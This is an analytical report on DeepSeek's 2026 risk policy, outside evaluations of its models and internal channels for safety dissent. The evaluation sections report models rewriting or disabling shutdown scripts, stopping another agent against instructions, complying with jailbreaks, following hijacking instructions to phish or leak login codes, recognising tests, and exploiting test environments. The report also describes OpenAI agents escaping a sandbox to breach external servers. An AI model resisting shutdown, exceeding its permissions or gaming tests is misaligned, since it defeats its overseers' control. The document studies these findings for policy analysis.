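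The policy has some protection against this drift. DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, and its evaluators must consider the cumulative contribution as well as the marginal one. DeepSeek could therefore withhold an L1 model if an honest assessment found the cumulative risk unacceptable. But it would have to make that decision without a red-line analysis, and at a tier where models are normally released under the policy.

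Frontier labs and their critics have no agreed alternative to DeepSeek's policy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced ones. It also recommends tiers, but with openness dependent on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. DeepSeek's policy comes close to that at L2 and L3, but at L1 the main condition is that somebody else has already released a stronger model.

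### How binding the policy is

ChinaTechNews, a minor site that wrongly places DeepSeek in Beijing, reports two gaps in the policy. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. The Chinese coverage supports this, as none of it quotes a number for any red line, and 智东西 asks how anyone will quantify the safety margin.

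"Sufficient margin" has no number attached, so two careful people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the margin exists. A numerical rule might forbid DeepSeek from publishing a model that more than doubles an amateur's chance of completing some dangerous task (the threshold is invented). Outsiders could argue about such a test, but they could also tell whether the model had failed it, which would make it much easier to hold DeepSeek to the rule.

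The margin matters most at L3, where the public would learn least. DeepSeek has to record its conclusion internally. That record has some value because it makes particular people write down their reasoning, and a regulator or a court might later ask to read it. But it doesn't let outside researchers find errors before the weights are released.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and the card or accompanying report will include a statement confirming that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy. According to 智东西, the statement has to name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of any outside evaluation, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. These details make it more useful than a bare confirmation would be. The V3.2 model card contained nothing comparable.

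The value of these statements will depend on how much DeepSeek puts in the summaries. It could keep the promise with a few sentences reporting that the model passed in all four areas, or with several pages of scores and failed attacks. Outsiders can check some of the claims about open-weight models, since they can download the weights and run similar tests. They can't do this for models that DeepSeek doesn't publish, or for the guardrails on its servers.

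Enforcement is up to DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy keeps the people who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who manage releases, which should make product deadlines less likely to influence test results. But no outside body has to approve a release, and none of the accounts mentions a penalty for ignoring the rules. The ethics committee also reviews major changes to the policy, so the company can rewrite conditions that become inconvenient. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep their voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Guancha asks how DeepSeek will rate its next important model and how much of the decision it will disclose.

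### The case for DeepSeek's approach

DeepSeek opens the document by restating its commitment to open weights and says it aims to manage their risks while keeping their benefits. Some of these benefits concern safety. Outside researchers can examine how an open model behaves without asking its developer's permission. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt a model to defend their own networks. They also depend less on a single company whose service might fail. A policy based only on the ways a model could be misused would overlook these benefits, and would tend to favour closing models even where defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

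This is a good argument against treating openness as a danger in itself, which DeepSeek's policy avoids doing. The argument is harder to apply to a particular release. The ability to find security flaws can help a hospital repair its network or a criminal break into it, and the balance depends on who acts first. In chemistry and biology the balance is probably worse, since a new way to make a weapon doesn't usually come with a quick way to protect people against it.

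There is also a reasonable defence of leaving out the numbers. DeepSeek calls its framework systematic, practical and able to evolve, according to 每日经济新闻, and fixed scores date quickly. A test that only the best models can pass one year may be easy for most models the next, and a limit based on it would then either block harmless models or become meaningless. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a known test without removing the underlying ability. Comparing each candidate with the best current models avoids some of these problems because the comparison stays up to date.

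But a company could publish this year's limits with a date and explain any changes next year, so the speed of progress is a better argument for updating the figures regularly than for leaving them out. The case for keeping parts of a red-line analysis private is stronger, because a full account of how testers got dangerous help from a model could serve as instructions. DeepSeek could withhold those details and still publish its estimate of the margin.

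### The reported removal

Guancha reported at 17:30 on 4 December, less than 21 hours after the first wire item, that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. It published two pictures of the transparency centre, one from each day. Guancha based its description of the policy on a copy that social media users had saved.

No other outlet is known to have confirmed the removal. 新京报 published its article half an hour before Guancha's without mentioning the removal, and ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current on 5 December. DeepSeek is not known to have explained the removal or restored the document. The pictures are decent evidence that the transparency centre stopped listing the policy, but they don't show whether DeepSeek deleted the PDF, which had its own address on a separate company server.

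Nobody has offered a sourced reason, so it would be wrong to pick one. The possibilities have very different implications, though:

- If DeepSeek posted the document too early or found a mistake in it, the removal means little, provided that a corrected version appears. Any difference between the two texts would then be worth reading closely, above all in the rules for L3 and the promises about model cards.
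- If the company was reacting to its users, the pressure for silence was commercial. Guancha reports that many developers feared the policy meant the end of DeepSeek's open releases. DeepSeek might still follow the policy internally, but the public would have lost the official text against which to judge its conduct.
- If officials asked for the removal, this would be the most direct evidence yet for the secrecy view: the state would have stopped a favoured lab from explaining how it handles dangerous models. The Chinese press went on discussing the policy in detail on 4 December, which counts slightly against a general order to suppress it. An instruction to DeepSeek alone would leave no such trace.
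- If DeepSeek has changed its mind about the rules themselves, the loss is greater, because the tests and approvals may disappear along with the document.

People can still read the policy in saved copies, but these don't bind DeepSeek, which could say the text was a draft or is out of date. The next model card will be better evidence than the website of whether DeepSeek still follows the policy. If the card contains the promised confirmation and a summary of results in all four areas, DeepSeek is still following that part of the policy, whether or not the PDF is back online.

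## What outside tests found in DeepSeek's models

Two Chinese groups tested successive versions of DeepSeek's 2026 models, and both found the newer versions safer. The safeguards were still weak against deliberate attacks, especially when a model ran without guardrails. Both groups also saw a model interfere with software meant to shut it down. The change since R1 is harder to measure because none of the evaluators discussed here put R1 and the latest models through the same tests.

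### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. On 30 September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It did this under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish its findings.

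When the agency used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The agency also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions divert an agent from the job its user gave it. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. In one of these tests, DeepSeek's model tried to leak two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

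CAISI calls R1-0528, released in May 2025, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, ahead of the newest, V3.1, which came out that August.

The evaluator was hardly neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI", and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. But the jailbreak result holds up, because DeepSeek had reported much the same thing about its own model, despite having the opposite interest and using different questions. In tests it published in Nature two weeks earlier, R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of jailbreak attempts.

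The size of the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is less certain. Ticong reports that the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using the developers' services, but they could have done that only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. The testers had to use GPT-5 and Opus 4 with whatever filters their developers run, so the gap, like those in DeepSeek's own comparisons in Nature, is a poor guide to which lab trained its model better.

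The same evaluation covered political content, which is a matter of content control rather than systemic risk. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Ticong puts the rate for V3.1 at 5 percent of answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

#### V4-Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's models again in April 2026, testing the preview version of V4-Pro. The results, published on 1 May, cover the model's capabilities and running costs but not jailbreaks or hijacking, so they can't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved since 2025.

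CAISI's results help show how much V4-Pro could help someone misusing it. The model solved an estimated 32 percent of a set of difficult hacking exercises, against 46 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To compare overall ability, the agency estimated how able each model was and how hard each question was, using a scale on which a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are roughly twelve times as high. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro had looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier.

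CAISI did test safeguards on another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which came out that June. It found the model potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, presumably including DeepSeek's. This favourable result shows that CAISI does not simply mark down everything from China.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the American research group FAR.AI found that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but that its safeguards failed in 98 to 100 percent of attacks.

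### Fangcun's tests of V4.1-Flash

Fangcun AI is a safety organisation in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of whether DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, exceeds its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people when acting as an agent. The results are known mainly through a Reuters story, which AsiaOne republished in full as *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

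Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios where it could blackmail someone, where it had access to potentially dangerous tools, and where the instructions explicitly allowed a shutdown.

The shutdown results depended heavily on wording. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when it received only a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2 percent when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. It seems to have treated the warning as an obstacle to finishing its task, since a model with a firm aim of staying switched on would presumably have resisted in both cases. Fangcun's researchers interpret the results the same way, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

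A clear instruction almost removed this problem. But in a separate long-running task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it. So clear instructions don't always work, and nobody can write one in advance for every situation an agent will meet.

According to AsiaOne, Fangcun said it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It tested the models through the public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October, so Fangcun may have spent the first two weeks testing older models.

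Blanco (2026) adds, in a post on a hosting company's blog titled *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, that Fangcun built five of the 34 tests itself and that the model's results came close to those of leading American models. The post is a second-hand account, and the comparison with American models needs better support.

Fangcun also has conflicting interests. As a young evaluator, it gains attention by finding something alarming in a famous model, but it may also want work from Chinese developers. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm in November to test its Hy4 model before release. Reuters called the DeepSeek report an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the agency's request for comment.

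### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4-Pro

DeepSeek paid for the most thorough of these evaluations, which Concordia AI published on 25 November 2026. The 84-page report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers the August version of V4-Pro (V4-Pro-0813) alongside the April version and three competitors: Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the report includes 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and seven how well it withstands attacks.

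Overall, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones in every area. The results by area were:

- **Cyberattacks:** The model can help people find and exploit security flaws, which makes such attacks easier for them. It could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, and Le Monde Informatique reports that it struggled with long, complicated operations.
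- **Biology:** It beat human baselines on some tests, and might make certain work easier for people who lack the knowledge, such as fixing failed laboratory procedures or interpreting DNA sequences. This falls short of showing that it could help at every stage of making a weapon.
- **Chemistry:** It knows a lot, but other models did better on advanced reasoning and on knowledge of hazardous compounds.
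- **Harmful manipulation:** Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more often than before, though clearly less often than the competing models.
- **Loss of control:** It had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

#### The shutdown result

The figure that made headlines comes from the loss-of-control tests. Concordia AI confirms that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. These percentages cover only test cases that gave the model a shutdown script to interfere with, so they don't estimate how often it would resist in ordinary use. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, points out that the public summary doesn't give the number of cases,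 so readers can't judge how much of either figure is due to chance.

The model was the same in both conditions, so the fall from 40 to 12 percent is to the credit of the guardrails.

#### Resistance to attack

Concordia AI also scored the model's safety out of 100 and repeated the tests while attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. The scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

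V4-Pro-0813 was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study when its guardrails were on, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. DeepSeek had reported the same pattern for R1 in Nature, which is why its later risk policy requires a test without guardrails before the company publishes a model's weights.

Even the tests without guardrails probably understate the risk from downloaded copies. Concordia AI used black-box testing, sending the model requests through an interface and examining the responses, with the trained refusals still in place.

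The evaluation also shows a weakness in the risk policy that DeepSeek published a week later. The policy would have placed V4-Pro-0813 in L1, the lowest tier, because the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models, even though its safety scores drop sharply under attack. Concordia AI warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

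#### A paid evaluator

The obvious reason to doubt the results is that DeepSeek paid for the tests. Concordia AI says that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, regardless of the results, and that DeepSeek had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests. A fixed fee removes the reward for a positive verdict in this report, but an evaluator may still want repeat business. Concordia AI also offers consulting and helped write the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines, so the two have reasons to stay on good terms.

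The evaluator also had its reputation to protect. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and a whitewash of China's best-known lab would have hurt its standing there. The payment is mainly a reason to be wary of the flattering findings, such as the improvement over the April model. The shutdown result and the collapse under attack reflect badly on the client, so the payment gives no reason to doubt them.

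### When a model suspects a test

Both Chinese groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. According to Faisal, 80 percent of the runs without guardrails in the shutdown test of V4-Pro-0813 showed signs of this. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark in which language models control robots, found the same in V4.1-Flash, whose reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 39 percent of hazardous episodes and 31 percent of harmless ones. When the researchers changed how they classified the reasoning, the first figure rose only slightly, to between 40 and 42 percent.

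This makes the shutdown results hard to interpret, because signs of a test could raise or lower the rate of interference. If they make the model behave better than usual, the true rate is higher than 40 percent. But they may also lead the model to treat the shutdown script as an obstacle in a puzzle, when it might leave the script alone in real use. Concordia AI asks for care in interpreting these results and, Faisal reports, warns against reading intent into the model's behaviour.

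Test awareness also weakens the claim that newer versions are safer. If the August model recognises tests more often than the April model did, and behaves well when it does, its scores could improve even if its conduct in real use stayed the same. To rule this out, evaluators would have to compare how often each version recognised a test.

Concordia AI also found in its logs that the model had some tendency to search directly for answers, or to exploit flaws in the test environment, instead of solving the problem it was given. Few of these attempts led to an exact shortcut, so they probably didn't distort the scores much. The tendency resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek had described in its own agents.

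### Comparing versions

A comparison between two versions of a model is sound when the same testers run the same tests on both under the same conditions. Only three of the six comparisons below come close to that.

| Versions | Evidence | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (January to August 2025) | CAISI tested all three and found R1-0528 the most secure | **Yes.** Security did not improve steadily. |
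| V4-Pro, April and August 2026 | Concordia AI found the August model substantially safer | **Yes**, though DeepSeek paid and test awareness may have played a part. |
| Earlier V4 models and V4.1-Flash-1017 | Fangcun found the newer model safer in several tests | **Mostly.** The models may also differ in size and purpose. |
| R1-0528 and V4-Pro-0813 | 94 percent compliance in one study, a drop of 40 to 65 points in the other | **No.** The attacks, questions and scales differ. |
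| V4-Pro-0813 without guardrails and V4.1-Flash-1017 | Interference with shutdown in 40 and 39 percent of cases | **No.** The near match is a coincidence of two different set-ups. |
| V4-Pro-0813 with guardrails and V4.1-Flash-1017 | 12 and 39 percent | **No**, for the same reason. |

The sound comparisons support the claim that DeepSeek's models became less likely to do harmful things in tests during 2026. Two groups found this independently, one of them without payment from DeepSeek. No comparable evidence shows that the models' trained safeguards have become hard to break. In that respect, the 2025 and 2026 results look similar, even though their numbers don't match.

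### An evaluation DeepSeek could not veto

By September 2025, DeepSeek had reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks but published no results. Fourteen months later, it paid outsiders to examine similar risks. According to Stan, Concordia AI told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

That agreement is better evidence of openness than the publication alone. A company that can read a report before deciding whether to release it can withhold bad results without the public knowing how many. DeepSeek gave up that choice and accepted the risk of an embarrassing headline, which the report then produced. The report also covers help for hackers, biological knowledge and interference with shutdown. Under the secrecy view, a favoured lab would go quiet on these subjects, and DeepSeek's own papers had contained very little about them.

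DeepSeek took a limited risk. It presumably chose the evaluator, the model and the timing, and may have known roughly what to expect from its own tests. The report came out more than three months after the model, too late to affect the decision to release it. The findings were also good news for a company that reportedly plans to list its shares, since an outside body found the model safer than the last one and its dangerous abilities weaker than those of the leading models. And black-box tests don't show how DeepSeek's staff handle risk internally.

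The account of the agreement comes from Concordia AI alone. DeepSeek let someone else publish the unfavorable results and did not respond when the South China Morning Post asked about the evaluation. A company can distance itself from an outsider's report more easily than from its own words. DeepSeek would show more openness if it repeated the 40 percent figure in a model card and explained what it was doing about it.

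## Who can raise safety concerns inside DeepSeek

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Voice is effective largely because managers listen more carefully to a critic who might resign. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which gave poor service although its customers could switch to lorries. The most demanding customers did switch, and the managers could ignore the lost income because they could rely on public money.

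In Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, loyalty makes people put off leaving and try to change things instead. Hirschman also saw that people can never fully leave an organisation whose mistakes affect everyone. Resigning from an AI lab over a dangerous model doesn't protect a researcher from that model, so the researcher may stay to keep some influence, or leave and keep objecting from outside.

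### How travel limits could affect critics

DeepSeek reportedly stopped some researchers from travelling freely in early 2025, and since May 2026 selected AI staff have reportedly needed official permission to go abroad. By Hirschman's argument, these restrictions may weaken the leverage of anyone at the company who worries about safety, because they can't credibly threaten to join a lab in London or California. The restrictions may also give them more reason to speak up, because they have to live with whatever the company does next.

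A made-up example shows how either effect could be stronger. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is too dangerous to release. She values staying silent at 0 and leaving for a foreign lab at 3. Speaking up has a 40 percent chance of changing the decision, which she values at 10, but it also causes bad feeling, which she values at −2. Speaking up is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, which is less than leaving, so she leaves.

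Now she can't go abroad, and her best other job at home is worth −1 to her. If nothing else has changed, speaking up is her best choice. But her managers know she has fewer options, so the chance that they listen may fall to 20 percent. A quarrel is also riskier, and the harm it does her may rise to 3. Speaking up is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, and she keeps quiet. The limits lead someone who would have left to speak up instead only if they don't weaken her position too much.

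A researcher whose passport DeepSeek holds might get it back by quitting. But under the official rules of 2026, the state selects people for their importance, regardless of their employer, so a researcher who left could still need permission to travel.

Neither rule stops staff from moving to another Chinese lab, and the threat to leave should carry some weight. According to the business news site Huxiu's summary of remarks attributed to Liang, a stable team is the one interest he won't give up, and DeepSeek loses far fewer people than its competitors. Low turnover may mean that staff are content, or that they have few good alternatives. DeepSeek reportedly made its first outside investors promise not to hire its staff. If Tencent made the same promise when it joined the second round, DeepSeek's staff can't move to one of the country's largest AI employers.

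### A company with "no organisation"

The remarks come from a leaked transcript of Liang's nearly four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026. Liang speaks in public so rarely that the transcript is the best guide to how he runs the company. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online, and that DeepSeek did not confirm the document. Huxiu published the text but warned that it had not checked the recording. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and an AI system edited it, without marking who is speaking. It is decent evidence of Liang's general views but not of his exact words.

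In the transcript, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek has "no organisation" and runs on a shared, unwritten vision. In the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he adds that he doesn't decide everything himself and that his authority rests on consensus. Assigned projects should take up no more than half of an employee's time, and employees choose what to do with the rest, so a researcher who wanted to study how a model deceives people could presumably start without asking permission.

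Liang also describes a pricing decision in which the staff's feelings seem to have mattered. DeepSeek had set a high price for one of its models because it feared too much demand, and the team was unhappy. When Liang cut the price to a quarter of that, people cheered in the company's chat group. He doesn't say their complaints caused the cut, but he clearly knew about them and was glad to have pleased the team.

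A safety objection would be harder to make. The staff who disliked the high price shared Liang's goal of having as many people as possible use the model. Someone who asks DeepSeek to withhold a model's weights wants the opposite. Liang says in the same transcript that the vision requires open source and that the company could not hold together without the vision. In a firm that runs on consensus, this person would have to argue against what everyone agrees on, with no written procedure to appeal to. Loyalty might encourage such a person to speak, as Hirschman expected, but colleagues could easily see the objection as disloyal.

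凤凰网科技 quotes Liang as saying in May that he expected to open even the strongest models because he could see no benefit in closing them. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) also reported that DeepSeek would probably keep its top models open. By December, the company had a policy that could require it to withhold some of them. Its safety staff may have persuaded him, but so may officials, outside evaluators or the growing strength of the models. The accounts of the policy don't say who proposed it.

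In the transcript, Liang also describes a stage at which a model can develop its own next version. He sees this as a step toward artificial general intelligence, while the risk policy treats a model's ability to improve itself as a possible cause of loss of control. Huxiu's summary of the meeting has sections on vision, technology, business, competition and management, but none on risk.

Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts spread Liang's leaked comments on the company's reliance on Nvidia chips and on China's lag in AI. The round went ahead by October, but employees had seen that a frank remark could disrupt a fundraising worth billions of dollars, even when it came from the founder and had nothing to do with safety.

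### Safety staff and public statements

DeepSeek employs people to work on safety. Its ethics committee includes members of a safety team, and the company wrote in September 2025 that it has testers attack its models. The unpublished evaluation that Chang and Hsiao describe, if it took place, also required people. Coverage of the risk policy doesn't include how many people do this work or who leads them.

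Chen Deli, a senior researcher, has spoken more openly about harm from AI than any other DeepSeek employee. On 7 November 2025 Chen appeared at the World Internet Conference, a government-organised event in Wuzhen, with the chief executives of five other companies from the province. Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, called this DeepSeek's first public appearance since Liang attended the Xi meeting in February.

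Asked about DeepSeek's success and its open-source approach, Chen said that AI would be a great help to people in the short term but could threaten jobs within five to ten years. Within ten to twenty years, he said, it might take over the rest of the work people do, and society could face a "massive challenge". Technology companies would then have to act as defenders. He was very positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* adds that DeepSeek urged companies to disclose which professions are likely to disappear.

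Chen spoke about mass unemployment, an uncomfortable subject for any government, on an official stage. This suggests that companies favoured by the state may do more than celebrate AI. But DeepSeek had sent him there, so he was not defying his employer. He didn't criticise any of its models, and the reports of his remarks don't mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. His appearance shows that a senior employee could talk about the long-term dangers of AI in general, but not whether a junior employee could object to an upcoming release.

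DeepSeek researchers also reportedly helped write an article on China's AI rules, published in *Science* in October 2025, but the evidence for their involvement is weak. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025), from a cryptocurrency news site, names DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers as authors. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) describes a team led by Tongji University's law school and doesn't mention either company. CoinCentral's headline also presents the view of some employees and academics as the company's position.

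The two reports also differ in emphasis. Xinhua highlights the finding that China's system encourages open-source innovation while keeping risks under control. According to CoinCentral, the paper also called for more transparency and better channels for feedback. Companies must register many AI services before launch, and the regulator often gives little explanation when it rejects one. The paper warned that exempting open-source models from registration could create risks, and called for leading AI firms to accept independent checks.

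Most of this is criticism of the regulator, and any company that must register its products would like clearer reasons for a rejection. The points about open-source exemptions and independent checks are more striking, because acting on them would mean more scrutiny of DeepSeek itself. If the attribution is right, employees of a favoured lab mildly criticised Chinese regulation under their own names in a leading foreign journal, eight months after Liang attended the Xi meeting.

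The Nature paper of September 2025, which reported poor results for R1 without a filter, is also part of this record. Each of these statements had some form of approval from the company, a conference or a journal.

### What the ethics committee can stop

Under DeepSeek's risk policy, safety concerns formally go to the company's AI science and technology ethics committee. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to 刘, they come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. Guancha reports that the committee supervises how DeepSeek carries out the policy, considers major changes to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

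Drawing members from different teams gives the committee useful knowledge but doesn't make it independent. If each team supplied one member, safety would have one vote in seven, and the product and operations members would have to explain any delay to their own colleagues. Safety's actual share may be larger or smaller. Neither account names the members or explains who appoints them, how they vote, or whether the chair reports to Liang.

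Formally, the committee can block the release of weights at L2 and L3, the upper two risk tiers. It has no veto at L1, where V4-Pro-0813 would have fallen, and the accounts mention its approval only for open weights, not for the hosted service. Liang controls the company and could presumably replace the committee's members. An internal committee can still slow a founder down, because his staff would see him overrule it.

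State rules may give the committee more power than DeepSeek's policy does. China's AI ethics measures of April 2026 require companies to set up committees, which have the same Chinese name as DeepSeek's. So DeepSeek probably created its committee to comply, although the accounts of its policy don't make the connection.

| | DeepSeek's risk policy, as reported | The state's ethics measures |
|---|---|---|
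| **Members** | At least seven, from seven kinds of team | Must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation |
| **Outside experts** | Invited when needed | Invited advisers must have no direct interest and can't vote |
| **Power to stop work** | Must approve open weights at L2 and L3 | Can reject a project, or suspend or end one it has approved |
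| **Independence** | Evaluators work separately from the people who manage releases | The company must provide staff, offices and money, and ensure that the committee works independently |
| **Outside checks** | None reported | Registration and a yearly report to the authorities; a second review by experts for listed projects |

If the measures apply to DeepSeek's main models, the committee could halt development of a model at any tier. It would check, among other things, whether people can control and intervene in the system and whether the company has an emergency plan. It would normally have 30 days to decide, and would have to review approved projects again at least once a year. Some members would have to come from outside the company, because the measures apply the membership rules in China's general regulation on science and technology ethics reviews. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy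 mention only internal teams and invited experts, so it is unclear whether the committee meets this requirement.

The measures require independence but don't define it. They also let projects skip the second review if another registration or approval system already covers them and includes ethical requirements. The measures list generative AI services as one area where this can happen, so DeepSeek's chatbot might qualify.

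An ethics committee may also have political duties. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated an earlier draft of the rules, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In its introduction, the centre explains that committees would confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. DeepSeek's risk policy doesn't cover content control, but the state's rules might require the same committee to handle it. An engineer worried about cyberattacks would then take the concern to people who also have to watch for political risks.

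### Reporting channels and protection

The ethics measures require companies, local authorities and ministries to keep channels for reporting ethics violations and to handle the reports they receive. An engineer at DeepSeek should therefore be able to report a breach inside or outside the company. The accounts of DeepSeek's own policy mention no channel for staff, although the committee receives incident reports. The full policy isn't public and may include such a channel.

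The duty covers only violations of laws and rules, and releasing a dangerous model might not violate any. The measures make the head of a project responsible for telling the committee when the project's risks change. This could leave the decision to report with the person who most wants the project to continue.

The right of appeal has a similar bias. If the committee rejects a project, the applicant has three working days to object, and the committee must decide again within seven working days if the grounds are good enough. The measures give no equivalent right to an engineer who thinks the committee was wrong to approve a project.

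The measures that created these committees also do not protect people who report concerns. They neither guarantee that a reporter's name stays confidential nor forbid a company to dismiss or demote that person, though other Chinese laws may offer some protection. Any channel under the measures leads to managers or officials, so the public would learn nothing from it. This would still satisfy the version of the duty view in which labs report privately to the state.

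### The dismissals at OpenAI

American labs also have conflicts over speech about safety. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), written for the Associated Press, gives the fullest account of both sides.

OpenAI had disclosed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.

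Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. He had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

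OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, particularly after a security incident, and someone can sincerely care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI did not publicly explain what the three had shared or which rule they had broken, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

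CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the fear that the dismissals will deter others from raising concerns, and the case gives no reason to think that safety staff are secure in American labs. But the public could learn more about this dispute than about a similar one at DeepSeek. The researchers published a letter under their own names and argued their case on social media, and the company had to answer within a day. A researcher in Hangzhou who did the same would risk more than losing their job if the information counted as a state secret.

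This makes a lack of news about safety disputes weaker evidence of their absence at DeepSeek than at OpenAI. Suppose, using invented figures, that each company has a 50 percent chance of a serious safety dispute in a given year, and that the public would have an 80 percent chance of hearing about one at OpenAI but only a 5 percent chance at DeepSeek. A year without news would lower the probability that a dispute had taken place to about 17 percent at OpenAI, but only to about 49 percent at DeepSeek.

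The true figure for DeepSeek may be higher than 5 percent, because information does get out. Unnamed people have told reporters about the passports, the investors and the private risk evaluation, and someone leaked a transcript of a four-hour meeting. But while many people outside the company know about a funding round, a disagreement over one model's test results might involve only a handful of researchers, and DeepSeek could probably work out which of them had talked.

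## Whether the state caused the changes: dates and comparison with other labs

DeepSeek disclosed more about the risks of its models in September 2025 and again in late 2026 than it had before Liang met China's leaders. The timing doesn't show that the state caused the change, because over the same two years models everywhere became more capable, other labs changed their practices, and foreign governments wrote their own rules.

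The release of R1 makes it especially hard to tell from DeepSeek's own history whether the state caused any change in its safety practice. Within a few weeks, DeepSeek was famous, had a model close to the best in the world, and had the attention of the premier and the president. Any of the three could explain a later change in its behavior. Fame brings outside researchers who look for faults, a stronger model gives its makers more to worry about, and officials may want the company either to stay quiet or to behave well.

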